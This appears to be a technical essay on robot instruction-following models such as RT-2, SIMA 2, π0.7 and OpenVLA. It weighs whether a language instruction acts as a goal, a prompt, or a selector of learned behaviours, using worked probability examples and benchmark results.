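Eysenbach and colleagues show that p(g | s, a) is exactly a Q-function for a reward that reflects how often the agent achieves g. The imitator therefore uses information about which actions lead to g. But it multiplies p(g | s, a) by β, so it can favor a common action over a better but rarer one.

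Suppose a robot's goal is to get an apple from a counter into an open drawer below. It can carry the apple there, which always works, or push it off the edge, which works half the time.

| Action | Share of the data | Chance of reaching the goal | Product | Imitator's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: carry the apple | 10% | 100% | 0.10 | 18% |
| B: push the apple | 90% | 50% | 0.45 | 82% |

The behaviour in the data reaches the goal 55% of the time. The imitator reaches it about 59% of the time (0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 0.5), while a policy that always carried the apple would reach it every time. A larger network or more recordings of the same kind would not help, since even a perfectly trained imitator would carry the apple only 18% of the time.

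Lifshitz and colleagues ran into something like this with STEVE-1. They found that the policy often failed to follow its instruction and acted as it had before fine-tuning. Their remedy was classifier-free guidance, the technique that SIMA 1 also uses to exaggerate the effect of the instruction. The formula above suggests why it helps. If the network has learned both the conditional and the unconditional action probabilities exactly, guidance with weight λ changes the result to

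guided p(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s) · p(g | s, a)^(1+λ)

In the drawer example, λ = 1 raises the share of carrying from 18% to 31%, and λ = 3 raises it to 64%. Guidance moves the imitator towards the action that works best, but it cannot introduce an action that isn't in the data.

The problem gets worse when one agent learns many goals from a shared pool of episodes. Suppose the robot already carries the apple to the drawer whenever someone asks it to, but nine commands in ten are to clear the counter, and for those it pushes the apple off the edge. Half of the pushes happen to land the apple in the drawer, so pooling and relabelling these episodes gives exactly the mixture in the table. Training on that mixture would cut the robot's success on the drawer command from 100% to 59%.

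Eysenbach and colleagues call this the averaging step. They prove that relabelled imitation can make a policy worse, and that repeating it can make the policy worse every time. Benjamin Eysenbach also co-wrote the 2019 paper on iterated supervised learning. The new results don't contradict that paper's theorem, since optimising a bound on an objective doesn't guarantee that the objective improves.

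In their experiments, this mattered most when the data was skewed. In a simple navigation problem with two destinations, the agent received one goal nine times as often as the other, and it learned a near-optimal route only to the common one. On the benchmark from the 2019 paper, correcting for the averaging step improved the median result by only 3%. The gain rose to 149% when the researchers skewed the distribution of actions in the data, and to 62% when they skewed the distribution of goals. They suspect that existing benchmarks may be accidentally easy because their data is close to uniform.

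The correction needs only one extra policy, which is trained to ignore the goal. It divides the goal-conditioned probabilities by this policy's and uses the ratios to reweight what the agent previously did for that goal. In the drawer example, the ratios are 0.18/0.10 for carrying and 0.82/0.90 for pushing, or about 2 to 1, which matches their true chances of success. Since the robot previously carried the apple on every drawer command, it would continue to do so.

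### Replies to the objection

Robot demonstrations are usually much better than the data in the drawer example. Ghosh and colleagues describe the recordings behind Octo as optimal demonstrations. If operators carried the apple 90% of the time and pushed it 10%, an imitator would succeed about 97% of the time by the same formula. The averaging step also disappears if each episode keeps the instruction the operator received and developers discard the failures, as they did for RT-1. For such data, the gap between imitation and optimal behaviour may be small, at least on the instructions and scenes the demonstrations cover.

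There is also a theoretical defence for agents that learn from their own attempts. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, considers a policy that imitates the successful episodes among those it produced, with a single definition of success. He proves that this cannot lower the success rate if the learning is exact, and he derives the size of the improvement from a quantity he calls *action-influence*:

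action-influence = (standard deviation of the actions' success chances / their mean)²

The mean and standard deviation weight each action by how often the current policy takes it. In the drawer example the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the action-influence is about 0.074. The success rate rises from 55% to 59.1%, which is also a relative gain of about 7.4%. Russo shows that the same number measures how far the policy has moved, using the χ² divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. When the method fails, it hardly changes the policy, so developers can detect the failure without running new trials. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and one round of imitation closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy.

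Russo also finds that if the agent collects new episodes after every small training step, imitating its successes is equivalent to REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, apart from the size of the steps. Whether imitation amounts to reinforcement learning therefore depends partly on whose episodes the agent imitates and how recent they are.

Russo left open where many rounds of this would lead. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that for a broad class of problems the policy's success rate converges to the best achievable with the actions it sometimes took at the start. In the drawer example, each round doubles the odds of carrying, because carrying works twice as often as pushing. The odds begin at 1 to 9 and reach 1,024 to 9 after ten rounds, giving a success rate of 99.6%. Convergence can be much slower when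 an episode involves many decisions. For problems with a single decision, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best result grows only with log(1/ε). For problems with more decisions, Brun and Sun's bound grows with a power of 1/ε that depends on the problem.

These theorems apply less directly to the robot systems. Octo and OpenVLA learned from fixed collections of recordings, so they had no second round of training on their own successes. π\*0.6 is closer to the setting of the theorems, since it also learns from its own attempts. The theorems also assume one definition of success, whereas a robot that follows instructions has hundreds. Eysenbach and colleagues had already noted that relabelled imitation leads to the best policy if the agent always collects new experience under the one command the user cares about.

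The formula is undefined when an instruction fits no recorded episode in a given scene. If no recording at this counter ended with an open drawer, both p(g | s, a) and p(g | s) are zero, and the formula for "open the drawer" becomes 0/0. The imitation loss then doesn't directly constrain how the robot responds to that command. It might open the drawer, having learned to at other counters, or it might pick up the apple as usual. Both policies could solve the training problem perfectly, so calling the instruction a goal isn't enough to predict which one the robot will follow. It also isn't enough to predict whether the robot would adapt if someone moved the apple.

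### Reinforcement learning in SIMA 2

SIMA 2 is a stronger case for the goal view because its reinforcement learning stage rewarded outcomes. Each practice task combined a starting state in a game, a text instruction, and a function that checked whether the agent had succeeded. For example, the agent might start near some trees with the instruction "gather wood", and the function would check for wood in the player's inventory. The agent earned a reward for completing the task, however it did so. Some tasks gave extra rewards intended to improve instruction-following.

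The SIMA team obtained most of these tasks by placing people in random game states and asking them to suggest several things to do from there. The team also ran the success checks over all recordings of human play, found moments when a player had completed a goal, and paired each with a nearby game state. This resembles hindsight relabelling, but the agent doesn't imitate the recorded actions. The recording supplies a task known to be possible, and the agent has to find its own way to do it.

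Rewards alone would not rule out the visual shortcut. If every starting state came with only one task, an agent could ignore the instruction and still earn the full reward. Asking people for several tasks per state discourages this, because the right behaviour then depends on the words. SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate, but it also has Gemini at its core, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

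An agent that pursues a goal should also stop once it reaches that goal. SIMA 2's supervised data includes moments after a completed task when the correct output is to do nothing. On some test tasks, a run counted as successful only if the agent took few actions after finishing.

The team then had SIMA 2 learn in ASKA, a Viking village-building game they had left out of its earlier training. One Gemini model proposed tasks that seemed achievable from the current state. Another scored video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success, and SIMA 2 trained on its scored attempts. To measure improvement separately from the choice of tasks, the team first used a fixed list, which included "Gather the berries" and "Extinguish the campfire". SIMA 2 initially succeeded at less than a quarter of the tasks on the list. After several rounds it succeeded at all of them, and its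 average score exceeded that of experienced human players.

In a further experiment, SIMA 2 practised in city scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds, and its scores also rose on most test tasks in natural landscapes. These scores need some caution because the same kind of model supplied the training signal and graded the final attempts. An agent could therefore improve by learning what the grader scores highly, although the team had calibrated the grading instructions against human preferences. The full ASKA experiment, in which Gemini also chose the practice tasks, provides a more independent test. Afterwards, a person gave the agent instructions for advancing through the game, and within an hour it had built a shelter, getting considerably further than SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2.

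## The view that an instruction is a prompt

The prompt view is strongest when the robot's controller is a language model, as in RT-2, which treats a command as a question about a picture. Lee writes that RT-2 worked by prompting, "like any LLM". The network computes an action the same way it would compute a caption. Its designers added no component for goals, and the training loss treats a command like any other text.

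Brohan and colleagues also report weak evidence that a command's effect depends on the model's earlier training, as we would expect if an instruction is a prompt. On commands that need arithmetic, such as moving a banana to the sum of two and one, the version of RT-2 built on PaLM-E succeeded in 35% of trials and the larger version built on PaLI-X in 25%. They attribute this to PaLM-E's different pretraining data. But the test had only four such commands with five trials each, so the difference is seven successes against five.

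### Writing a plan before moving

Language models often do better on hard questions if they write out intermediate steps first, which researchers call *chain-of-thought* reasoning. Brohan and colleagues tried this with RT-2 by training the PaLM-E version for a few hundred more steps on robot data in which a short written plan came before each action. In one example of this format, the instruction is "I'm hungry", the plan is "pick rxbar chocolate" (a snack bar), and eight action integers follow. After this training, the model responded to "Bring me a drink" with the plan "pick 7up can" and then a movement.

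The network writes its tokens in order, so the integers can depend on the plan:

p(plan, action | o, ℓ) = p(plan | o, ℓ) · p(action | o, ℓ, plan)

The first factor is ordinary language modelling, where the model infers that a hungry person might want a snack bar. The second factor is closer to what RT-2 had already learned, because "pick 7up can" has the same form as the commands in its robot data. The plan could therefore translate an unfamiliar request into a familiar one, which then selects a trained movement.

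Brohan and colleagues report only example runs for this variant, with no success rates, so we can't tell from the experiment how often the plans were sensible. We also can't tell whether the arm followed the plan or would have made the same movement without it.

### The fields of π0.7's prompt

π0.7 has a much longer prompt. Earlier models in its line received a short description of the task, while Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, borrow an idea from image generators, which often produce better pictures from more detailed prompts. Their model has about 5 billion parameters, most of them in a pretrained image-and-text model from Google called Gemma 3. Its prompt can contain seven kinds of information.

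| Field | Example | What it records in training | Setting when the robot runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | peel vegetables | the whole job | the user's command |
| Subtask | pick up the peeler | the current step | written by a second network or a person |
| Speed | 8000 | length of the episode in time steps, to the nearest 500 | a length that only 15% of the task's episodes beat |
| Quality | 5 | a score from 1 to 5 | always 5 |
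| Mistake | false | whether the robot made a mistake in this segment | always false |
| Control mode | joint | whether actions are commands to the joints or to the gripper's position | chosen for each task |
| Subgoal images | pictures from up to three cameras | how the scene looked a little later | drawn by an image generator, or left out |

People supplied the quality scores and marked the mistakes. The speed field is a duration in steps. Most of the robots take 50 steps a second, so 8,000 steps last 160 seconds. A lower number is a request for faster work.

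The task and subtask can be read as goals or as prompts. Speed, quality and mistakes describe how the robot does the task. The control mode changes the kind of numbers the network outputs, not the task, much as asking a chatbot for the same answer in French changes only the language.

The subtask "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle, whereas a subgoal image can show it. The robot obtains and uses these pictures as follows:

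1. A second network or a person supplies the current subtask.
2. A separate 14-billion-parameter image generator receives the camera images, the subtask and the speed, quality and mistake fields. It draws the scene as it should look at the end of that step.
3. π0.7 receives the drawings with the rest of the prompt and computes a chunk of 50 actions.
4. The generator makes new drawings when the subtask changes or after four seconds. Drawing takes 1.25 seconds, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime.

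Ai and colleagues trained the model mostly with real subgoal images, which they took from later frames of the same recording. They added generated images so that the model would also learn to work with the generator's imperfect output. Only a quarter of the training examples included subgoal images. Working out the movement is much easier when the model sees both the present frame and a later one, and it learned to do this considerably faster.

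π0.7 is similar to STEVE-1, in which a small network turns the user's sentence into a visual goal for the policy. In π0.7, the sentence prompts an image generator, and the generated image acts more like a goal for the arm. On the prompt view, a goal is therefore one of the things a prompt can contain.

### Learning from bad episodes

Developers usually train robots on good demonstrations and discard the rest. Ai and colleagues also kept clumsy demonstrations, failures and recordings of earlier models, including the attempts π\*0.6 made during its reinforcement learning. A policy that imitated all of this without labels would do the task badly about as often as it was done badly in the recordings. Labels that mark bad episodes as bad let the policy learn from them what bad work looks like.

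In the drawer example from the previous section, the robot carries the apple in 10% of its recordings and pushes it off the counter in the rest. Imitating only the successful recordings raises the share of carries to 18%. But suppose annotators gave every carry a quality score of 5 and every push a 2, whether or not the attempt succeeded. A policy that learned these labels exactly would carry the apple whenever the prompt specified quality 5.

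The general rule is again Bayes' rule, with q for the labels:

p(a | o, ℓ, q) ∝ p(a | o, ℓ) · p(q | o, ℓ, a)

An action becomes more likely in proportion to how often it came with the requested labels. Writing "Quality: 5" and "Mistake: false" therefore restricts the policy to the kind of behaviour that people had rated highly, rather than making the robot try harder. The speed setting likewise selects a pace that some recorded episodes reached.

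Deleting the pushes would give the same result in the drawer example but throw away nine-tenths of the data. Those recordings still show how apples, drawers and arms move. Ai and colleagues also argue that poor episodes put the robot in a wider range of situations, which makes the trained policy more robust.

During training, Ai and colleagues removed all three of the speed, quality and mistake labels from 15% of examples, and removed each one separately with a further 5% probability. If those removals are independent, about 73% of examples kept all three. They also dropped the subtask text from 30% of the examples that had subgoal images, but they never dropped the control mode. The model thus learned to act on incomplete prompts, so a user can leave some fields out.

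To test the labels, Ai and colleagues trained a version of π0.7 without them. It did worse on every task they compared, which included folding laundry, building boxes and making espresso, and the gap was widest in successful completions per hour. They then trained eight models to fold T-shirts and shorts, using the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the human demonstrations, or all of them. For each of these four datasets, they trained one model with labels and one without. The models with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, even though its average quality fell. Without labels, adding the poorer demonstrations could make the model worse.

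This is good evidence that the labels help a model learn from mixed data. It is weaker evidence about how the words affect the robot's behavior when it runs, because the models compared were trained separately. Changing only the score in one trained model's prompt, from 5 to 1, would test that more directly.

### Strengthening part of the prompt

Because π0.7 learned to act both with and without the labels, its developers can also exaggerate their effect. They use classifier-free guidance, which SIMA 1 and STEVE-1 apply to the instruction. SIMA 1 computes a score for each of a fixed set of actions, but π0.7's actions are continuous. Its version uses the slope of the log-probability, written ∇ₐ log π, which gives the direction in which a small change to the action would make it more probable. With C for the full prompt and C₀ for the prompt without the labels, each step from noise to movement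 follows

guided slope = ∇ₐ log π(a | o, C) + λ · [∇ₐ log π(a | o, C) − ∇ₐ log π(a | o, C₀)]

Ai and colleagues set the guidance weight λ to 1.3, 1.7 or 2.2.

Suppose the action is a single number, the gripper's forward speed. Without labels, the policy's predictions form a bell curve centred on 4 cm/s. With labels that ask for fast, good work, the centre moves to 5 cm/s, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The slope at speed a is then simply the centre minus a. At 5 cm/s the slope is 0 with the labels and −1 without them, so for λ = 1.3 the guided slope is

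0 + 1.3 × (0 − (−1)) = 1.3

The slope is positive, so the procedure raises the speed further. The guided curve is centred at 5 + λ, which is 6.3 cm/s for λ = 1.3 and 7.2 cm/s for λ = 2.2. The labels alone moved the centre by 1 cm/s, and guidance multiplies that shift by 1 + λ.

The example also shows that strong guidance can lead the policy to make movements that are rare in its training data, since fewer than one action in a thousand under the original curve is as fast as 7.2 cm/s. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) warns that high guidance weights can push actions to the extremes of what the policy can produce and make the robot's behaviour aggressive.

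Guidance also has a theoretical justification. An action's *advantage* is how much better it is, on average, than what the policy would normally do in the same situation. In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) prove that multiplying a policy's action probabilities by a factor that rises with the advantage produces a policy at least as good as the original. They also prove that guidance can do this multiplication without a separate network to estimate the factor. The proof assumes exact advantages and exact sampling, which no real robot has.

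Frans and colleagues also applied guidance to policies whose extra input was a goal state or goal image, and it helped on most of their tasks. When a simulated arm had to move one cube, working from camera images, the success rate rose from 13% to 37%, but with two cubes it fell from 10% to 7%. The kind of input that developers choose to strengthen matters, but π0.7's use of guidance doesn't in itself favour the prompt view, since the technique works on goals too.

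### Asking for better than expected

π\*0.6, the model before π0.7, has a simpler label for the manner of the work. Its prompt contains the task and then either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". Amin and colleagues produce the labels in several steps:

1. The robot attempts a task, and a person records whether it succeeded. An operator may also take over during the attempt to correct a mistake.
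2. A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict from the camera images and the command how many steps remain until success. Failed episodes count as taking a very long time.
3. For each action, software compares the prediction at that moment with what happened over the next stretch of the episode.
4. The action gets a positive label if the difference exceeds a threshold for that task. Human corrections always get a positive label.
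5. The policy trains on all the episodes, good and bad, with the label sometimes left out.

Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs 100 more steps to put the apple in the drawer. Fifty steps later, it predicts another 30. The total is now 80, so the advantage is +20. If the robot had dropped the apple, the new prediction might be 90 steps, for a total of 140 and an advantage of −40. A lucky push that drops the apple into the drawer will still get a positive label if the estimate covers enough steps to include the landing.

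When the robot runs, its prompt always includes the positive label, by default without extra guidance. Amin and colleagues report that on some of the hardest tasks, their method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. New practice data, human corrections and labels all contributed to those gains. But Amin and colleagues also compared their method with two other ways of learning from the same robot data, and the labels worked better than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies the method to shop robots that run on Nvidia's GR00T. It puts the text "Advantage=True" or "Advantage=False" before the instruction, and the robot always runs with "True".

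Such a label is hard to see as a goal. In the theory of goal-conditioned learning, an outcome is something true of a state of the world, but two attempts at folding a shirt can end with identical shirts even though one took twice as long and earned mostly negative labels. The label also doesn't specify a task by itself. Using it is closer to *return-conditioning*, in which a policy learns with the total reward of each episode as an extra input, and the user then asks for a high total.

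A defender of the goal view can answer that an outcome may include the time taken and any damage done along the way. "The apple is in the drawer within ten seconds, and nothing has fallen over" would cover much of what π0.7's speed and quality fields express. Frans and colleagues class hindsight relabelling with goals as a special case of return-conditioned imitation, since reaching a goal can itself be a reward. What counts as a goal is therefore partly a matter of definition. But such a broad definition would be much less useful, because it would no longer separate what the user wants done from how the robot should do it. It would also still leave out the control mode.

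In π\*0.6, the task sentence that comes before the label goes to two networks. The value function uses it to estimate how far the robot is from completing the task, which is what a goal is for in reinforcement learning. The policy receives the same sentence as text in its prompt. The sentence therefore works as a goal when the system judges an action, and it may work as a prompt when the system produces one.

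### Many abilities from one predictive model

In a broader version of the prompt view, how to control a robot is one of several questions a user can ask a general predictive model. NeuroAI Lab's *Robot Capabilities as Probabilistic Inference over Next Token Prediction* presents such a model, PsiBorg. Its base model learned from internet video by predicting the next token in sequences that represent images, depth, motion and camera position. The researchers then added robot videos and recordings that pair images with actions.

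PsiBorg uses the same network for choosing actions, simulating what happens next and tracking progress. The difference lies in which tokens the user supplies and which the model has to predict. To choose an action, it receives the current image and a picture of the goal, g. It first predicts the time Δt that separates them, and then the next chunk of actions:

p(Δt | o, g), then p(a | o, g, Δt)

NeuroAI Lab reports that the model's actions were much more accurate when it predicted the time first than when it used the goal image alone. The model adds this prediction to its own input before acting, much as RT-2 does with its written plan.

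PsiBorg offers at most suggestive evidence about what a language instruction does, because its prompt for choosing actions contains a goal image and no instruction. This makes it an example of a goal inside a prompt. The evidence is also preliminary, since the project page presented results mainly through videos and listed the paper, code and model as still to come.

### Whether the knowledge survives robot training

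A prompt works well in a chatbot because the model has a great deal of knowledge. The main objection to the prompt view is that training on robot actions may overwrite that knowledge. The imitation loss rewards a network for predicting movements, not for retaining facts such as what soup is or who Taylor Swift is. If the network loses such knowledge, the command is still a prompt in format, but it is no longer useful in the way a chatbot prompt is.

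RT-2 provides some evidence on this. Brohan and colleagues trained versions of the PaLI-X model in different ways and tested them with new objects, backgrounds and environments. These are the average success rates:

| Training | 5 billion parameters | 55 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data only, no pretraining | 9% | not tested |
| Pretraining, then robot data only | 42% | 52% |
| Pretraining, then robot and web data together | 44% | 63% |

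The large model gained 11 points from continued training on web data, which fits the worry about forgetting. With this training, the small model's average success rate combines a rise from 24% to 60% with the easier new objects and a fall from 50% to 29% with the harder new backgrounds. Training on robot data alone preserved most of the benefit of pretraining, since the small model still reached 42%, compared with 9% without pretraining. But a pretrained model may simply be better at recognising objects in a new kitchen, so the benefit need not consist of facts about the world.

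Newer systems protect the pretrained model more deliberately. π\*0.6 and π0.7 use a method called *knowledge insulation*, in which the action expert draws on the image-and-text model but its training errors do not change that model's weights. The image-and-text model learns separately by predicting tokens, including action tokens, from data that still includes questions about images and other web material. This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't guarantee that the action expert will use the knowledge the image-and-text model retains, and training on action tokens can still alter that model.

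π0.7's subgoal images offer another reply, because they bring in knowledge from a generator that never has to output motor commands. Ai and colleagues found that the pictures helped the robot with unusual requests, such as picking up the object someone would use to eat soup. This result is awkward for the prompt view as well as helpful to it. If the policy had kept the relevant knowledge and used it fully, a picture from another model should have added little to the choice of object, though it might still have helped the arm with the grasp. One way to separate these explanations would be to ask the robot's own image-and-text model, in words, which object is for eating soup. If it answered "the spoon" while the arm reached for a fork, the knowledge would have survived the training without controlling the movement.

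## The view that an instruction only selects among learned behaviours

The sceptical view is based on how people collect robot data. An operator often sets up a scene, performs one task in it many times and then moves on. A picture of the scene can then be enough to identify the task, so a network can learn to act from the picture without using the instruction. On this view, the network learns what people usually do in a scene, and the instruction has at most a weak influence on which learned behaviour it performs.

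An instruction can select a behaviour even if the network doesn't connect the words to their meaning. Suppose developers replaced every distinct sentence in the training data with an arbitrary code, so that "pick up the apple" became "17" and "open the drawer" became "52". The lowest possible imitation loss would stay the same, because the codes separate the recordings exactly as the sentences did. Only the network's earlier training on text would lead it to treat "grab the apple" as closer to "pick up the apple" than to "open the drawer". *APT* cites benchmark studies in which most models treated instructions like these codes, doing well on familiar sentences but failing on new objects, skills or combinations.

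### How much the sentence can add

Two quantities from information theory make the argument exact. The *conditional entropy* H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the sentence ℓ that remains once the camera image v is known. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The *conditional mutual information* I(a; ℓ | v) is how much the sentence reduces the uncertainty about the action a when the image is already known.

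Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, derive a bound on what the sentence can add, and Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, connect the same bound to the training loss:

1. The sentence reduces uncertainty about the action by exactly as much as the action reduces uncertainty about the sentence: I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a).
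2. The last term, H(ℓ | v, a), can't be negative, so I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).
3. The lowest average imitation loss for a policy that receives both the image and the sentence is H(a | v, ℓ). For a policy that receives only the image, it is H(a | v).
4. The difference between these losses is I(a; ℓ | v), so ignoring the sentence costs at most H(ℓ | v).

Suppose 95% of the recordings at the kitchen counter have the instruction "pick up the apple" and 5% have "open the drawer". Before the arm moves, the uncertainty about the sentence is

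H(ℓ | v) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

With an even split it would be 1 bit, and with only one instruction it would be zero.

Ignoring the instruction adds even less to the average loss over a whole episode, because once the gripper is halfway to the drawer, the image alone shows which task is under way. If an episode has 100 steps and only the first ten look the same under both instructions, the added loss is at most 0.029 bits per step for the 95/5 split and 0.1 bits per step for the even split.

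This small penalty can hide a serious failure. The image-only policy with the lowest loss would pick up the apple in 95% of runs and open the drawer in 5%, whatever the user asked for. On the same mix of commands, it would do the right thing about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). But it would open the drawer only 5% of the time when the user asked for that.

The bound applies directly to systems such as RT-1, RT-2 and OpenVLA, whose loss is a log-probability. π0 uses squared error, which isn't measured in bits, but ignoring the instruction also doesn't increase its loss if the image fully determines the instruction.

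### From a small cost to an ignored sentence

The bound shows that a policy can ignore the instruction and still fit the training data almost as well as possible. Xu and colleagues note that the image-only policy is simpler and conclude that training produces it. *APT* similarly says that when an action expert starts from random parameters, gradient descent is "biased toward" the image-only solution. Both claims are plausible, but the bound doesn't establish which policy training will produce.

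Lian and colleagues go further and write that when the information vanishes, the model cannot, in theory, learn any dependence on the sentence beyond what the image provides. That is too strong, because the bound describes the data and not the network. If the information is small but positive, the policy with the lowest loss still uses the sentence. If it is zero, a policy that ignores the words and a policy that finds the named object wherever it is both achieve the lowest loss. A network that begins as a pretrained image-and-text model already connects words with objects, which may make the second policy easier to learn.

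The argument also depends on H(ℓ | v) being small in real datasets, which Xu and colleagues assume rather than measure. H(ℓ | v) depends on how many tasks share a scene and how evenly the recordings are spread over them. Xu and colleagues correctly point out that the images are far more varied than the language, because each recording has many images but only one sentence. This doesn't guarantee that H(ℓ | v) is small, because the next recording in the same scene may have a different sentence.

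### Robots trained without instructions

To test how much the scenes alone reveal about the task, Lian and colleagues trained policies that never received an instruction. They built them by attaching an action module in the style of Nvidia's GR00T to Qwen3-VL, an image-and-text model with 4 billion parameters. They compared these policies with the same design trained on both images and instructions.

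| Test | Success with instructions | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tabletop tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| SimplerEnv, 4 tasks | 55.2% | near 0% |

RoboCasa is a simulated household, used here with a humanoid robot that moves objects between places such as plates, trays and cabinets. The policy without instructions did nearly as well as the one with them. If both averages come from 50 trials per task, chance alone could produce a three-point gap.

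The two policies had similar averages but differed more on individual tasks. The policy without instructions succeeded 26% of the time at moving an object from a plate to a bowl, compared with 60% for the policy with instructions. At putting a bottle in a cabinet, the policy without instructions succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 46% for the other. The similar averages therefore don't show that the two policies had learned the same behaviour.

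LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, divided into four suites of ten. In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene goes with one task, so a policy can do well without an instruction. In the Goal suite, tasks such as "put the bowl in the drawer" and "put the bowl on the stove" share one arrangement of objects. The score of 9.8% on this suite is about what a robot would get by choosing one of the ten tasks at random and doing it well. We would expect this pattern from the bound, since the image at the start of an episode leaves up to log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, of uncertainty about the task in the Goal suite and almost none in the others.

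Lian and colleagues also tried to estimate this uncertainty in the Goal suite by measuring how poorly their models predicted the instruction from the image. The ordinary policy's error was about 12 bits per token. The true uncertainty is at most 3.3 bits for the whole instruction, so the measurement mostly reflects how bad the model had become at predicting text.

For the last test, Lian and colleagues trained on two collections of real recordings, BridgeData V2 and the RT-1 data. The image-only policy had an action loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the policy with instructions. The researchers call these losses comparable, though the first is more than 60% higher. They then ran both policies in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the recordings, and the image-only policy almost never succeeded.

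Lian and colleagues treat that failure as their key evidence for the visual shortcut. It shows that a policy can fit its training data fairly well from images alone and still be useless in an unfamiliar setting. But the policy trained with instructions succeeded in more than half of its trials in the same simulator, so it evidently learned something different. More generally, hiding the instructions during training shows what a policy *could* do without them, but not what an ordinary policy does with the instructions it gets.

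### Taking the instruction away from a trained policy

A more direct test is to train a policy in the usual way and blank the instruction only when the robot runs. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) did this with five VLAs in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. The table gives the models' success rates on two LIBERO suites, with the correct instruction and with none.

| Policy | Object suite | Goal suite |
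|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 98% → 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | 97% → 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 94% → 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% → 32% | 93% → 6% |
| SmolVLA | 89% → 0% | not reported |

Wherever both suites have results, blanking the instruction hurt performance much more on Goal, where the image doesn't reveal the task. Grant and colleagues conclude that the scene determines which movement the policy selects, and that language matters only when the scene is ambiguous. They could also tell from the models' internal activity, with over 99% accuracy, which kind of prompt a model had received, even when that information had little effect on the movement. *LA4VLA* (2026), a paper on learning actions from language without images, also warns that a policy can appear to depend on language while associations between images and actions dominate its internal representations.

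In another test, Grant and colleagues instructed π0.5 *not* to do the task, and it completed the task in 29 of 30 runs. We would expect this if the scene or a few familiar words triggered a learned behaviour. It is hard to explain if π0.5 treats the instruction as a description of an outcome to bring about.

All five models had trained on LIBERO tasks, but their success on the Object suite without an instruction ranged from 96% to zero. This is also evidence that the data alone does not decide what a policy learns. The models differ in size, architecture and earlier training, any of which could affect how much they rely on the instruction.

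SmolVLA, a small model with 450 million parameters, failed in all 500 runs without an instruction. Yet when Zhang and colleagues asked it for a different object in a familiar scene, it still went to the location of the scene's original task. If the two teams' versions behave alike, SmolVLA needs an instruction to function, but the instruction has little influence on which object it picks. A blank instruction is also unfamiliar input, and a policy may fail on it for that reason alone.

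### What a revealing scene cannot test

A defender of the other views can reply that a benchmark can't show that a model is *unable* to use language if the scene alone reveals the task. On the Object suite, a policy can score close to 100% whether it understands the instructions or ignores them. The Goal suite does require the instructions, and Lian and colleagues' ordinary policy, a single network trained on all four suites, succeeded there 97.4% of the time.

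This reply refutes the claim that the instruction does nothing, but not the claim that it only selects among learned behaviours. The Goal suite uses the same ten instructions in training and testing, so a policy that used them only to choose among ten learned behaviours would pass. The reply also does little to reassure users whose robots did learn in scenes with one task each. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a different object in such scenes, the policies mostly kept acting on the original one.

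*APT* reports real-robot tests that give evidence on both sides. After π0.5 was fine-tuned on a storage task and a pick-and-place task, its success rate on single commands barely fell when the researchers changed a verb or a noun, or swapped objects between the tasks. This rules out a lookup that requires the exact training sentence. But when one prompt asked for both tasks in turn, π0.5 nearly always failed, typically by trying to put every object into the storage box, although it had managed the same tasks when the commands came one at a time. A policy that matches each prompt to the nearest familiar command could produce both results.

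If the problem lies in the data, part of the solution is to record several tasks in each scene, as Lian and colleagues recommend. In the counter example, changing the split from 95/5 to 50/50 more than triples the most that the instruction can contribute.

### What each view predicts

The three views predict different results when someone changes the instruction or the scene. These predictions are only tendencies, since a robot that pursues a goal can still drop the apple, and a model can misread a prompt. The last column covers two versions of the selection view, in which either the scene or the instruction selects the stored behaviour.

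Leaving the instruction blank is the weakest test for telling the views apart, because a goal-conditioned policy could also fall back on whatever people usually do in the scene, especially if some of its training examples had no goal. Swapping the instruction shows whether the scene alone determines the behaviour, but it can't distinguish a policy that pursues the new outcome from one that retrieves the movement trained with the new sentence. Moving the target can distinguish them, because the trained movement then leads to the wrong place.

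The last row concerns learning a task from examples in the input. A language model can often do this from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The equivalent for a robot would be a recording of the task in the model's input. The prompt view gives some reason to expect this to help, while the other two views don't.

| Change | If the instruction is a goal | If it is a prompt | If it only selects a learned behaviour |
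|---|---|---|---|
| Blank the instruction | No particular outcome to pursue, so the robot stops, wanders or does what is usual in the scene | The model continues from the image alone, probably with what is usual in the scene | The usual behaviour if the scene suggests one task, or one of several if it is ambiguous |
| Swap it for another task in the same scene | The robot pursues the new outcome | The robot does the new task if the model connects the words with what is in view | The robot keeps to the old task, or runs the movement trained with the new instruction |
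| Reword it with the same meaning | Same behaviour | Broadly the same behaviour, though wording may affect how well it goes | Same behaviour only if the new wording is close enough to a trained one |
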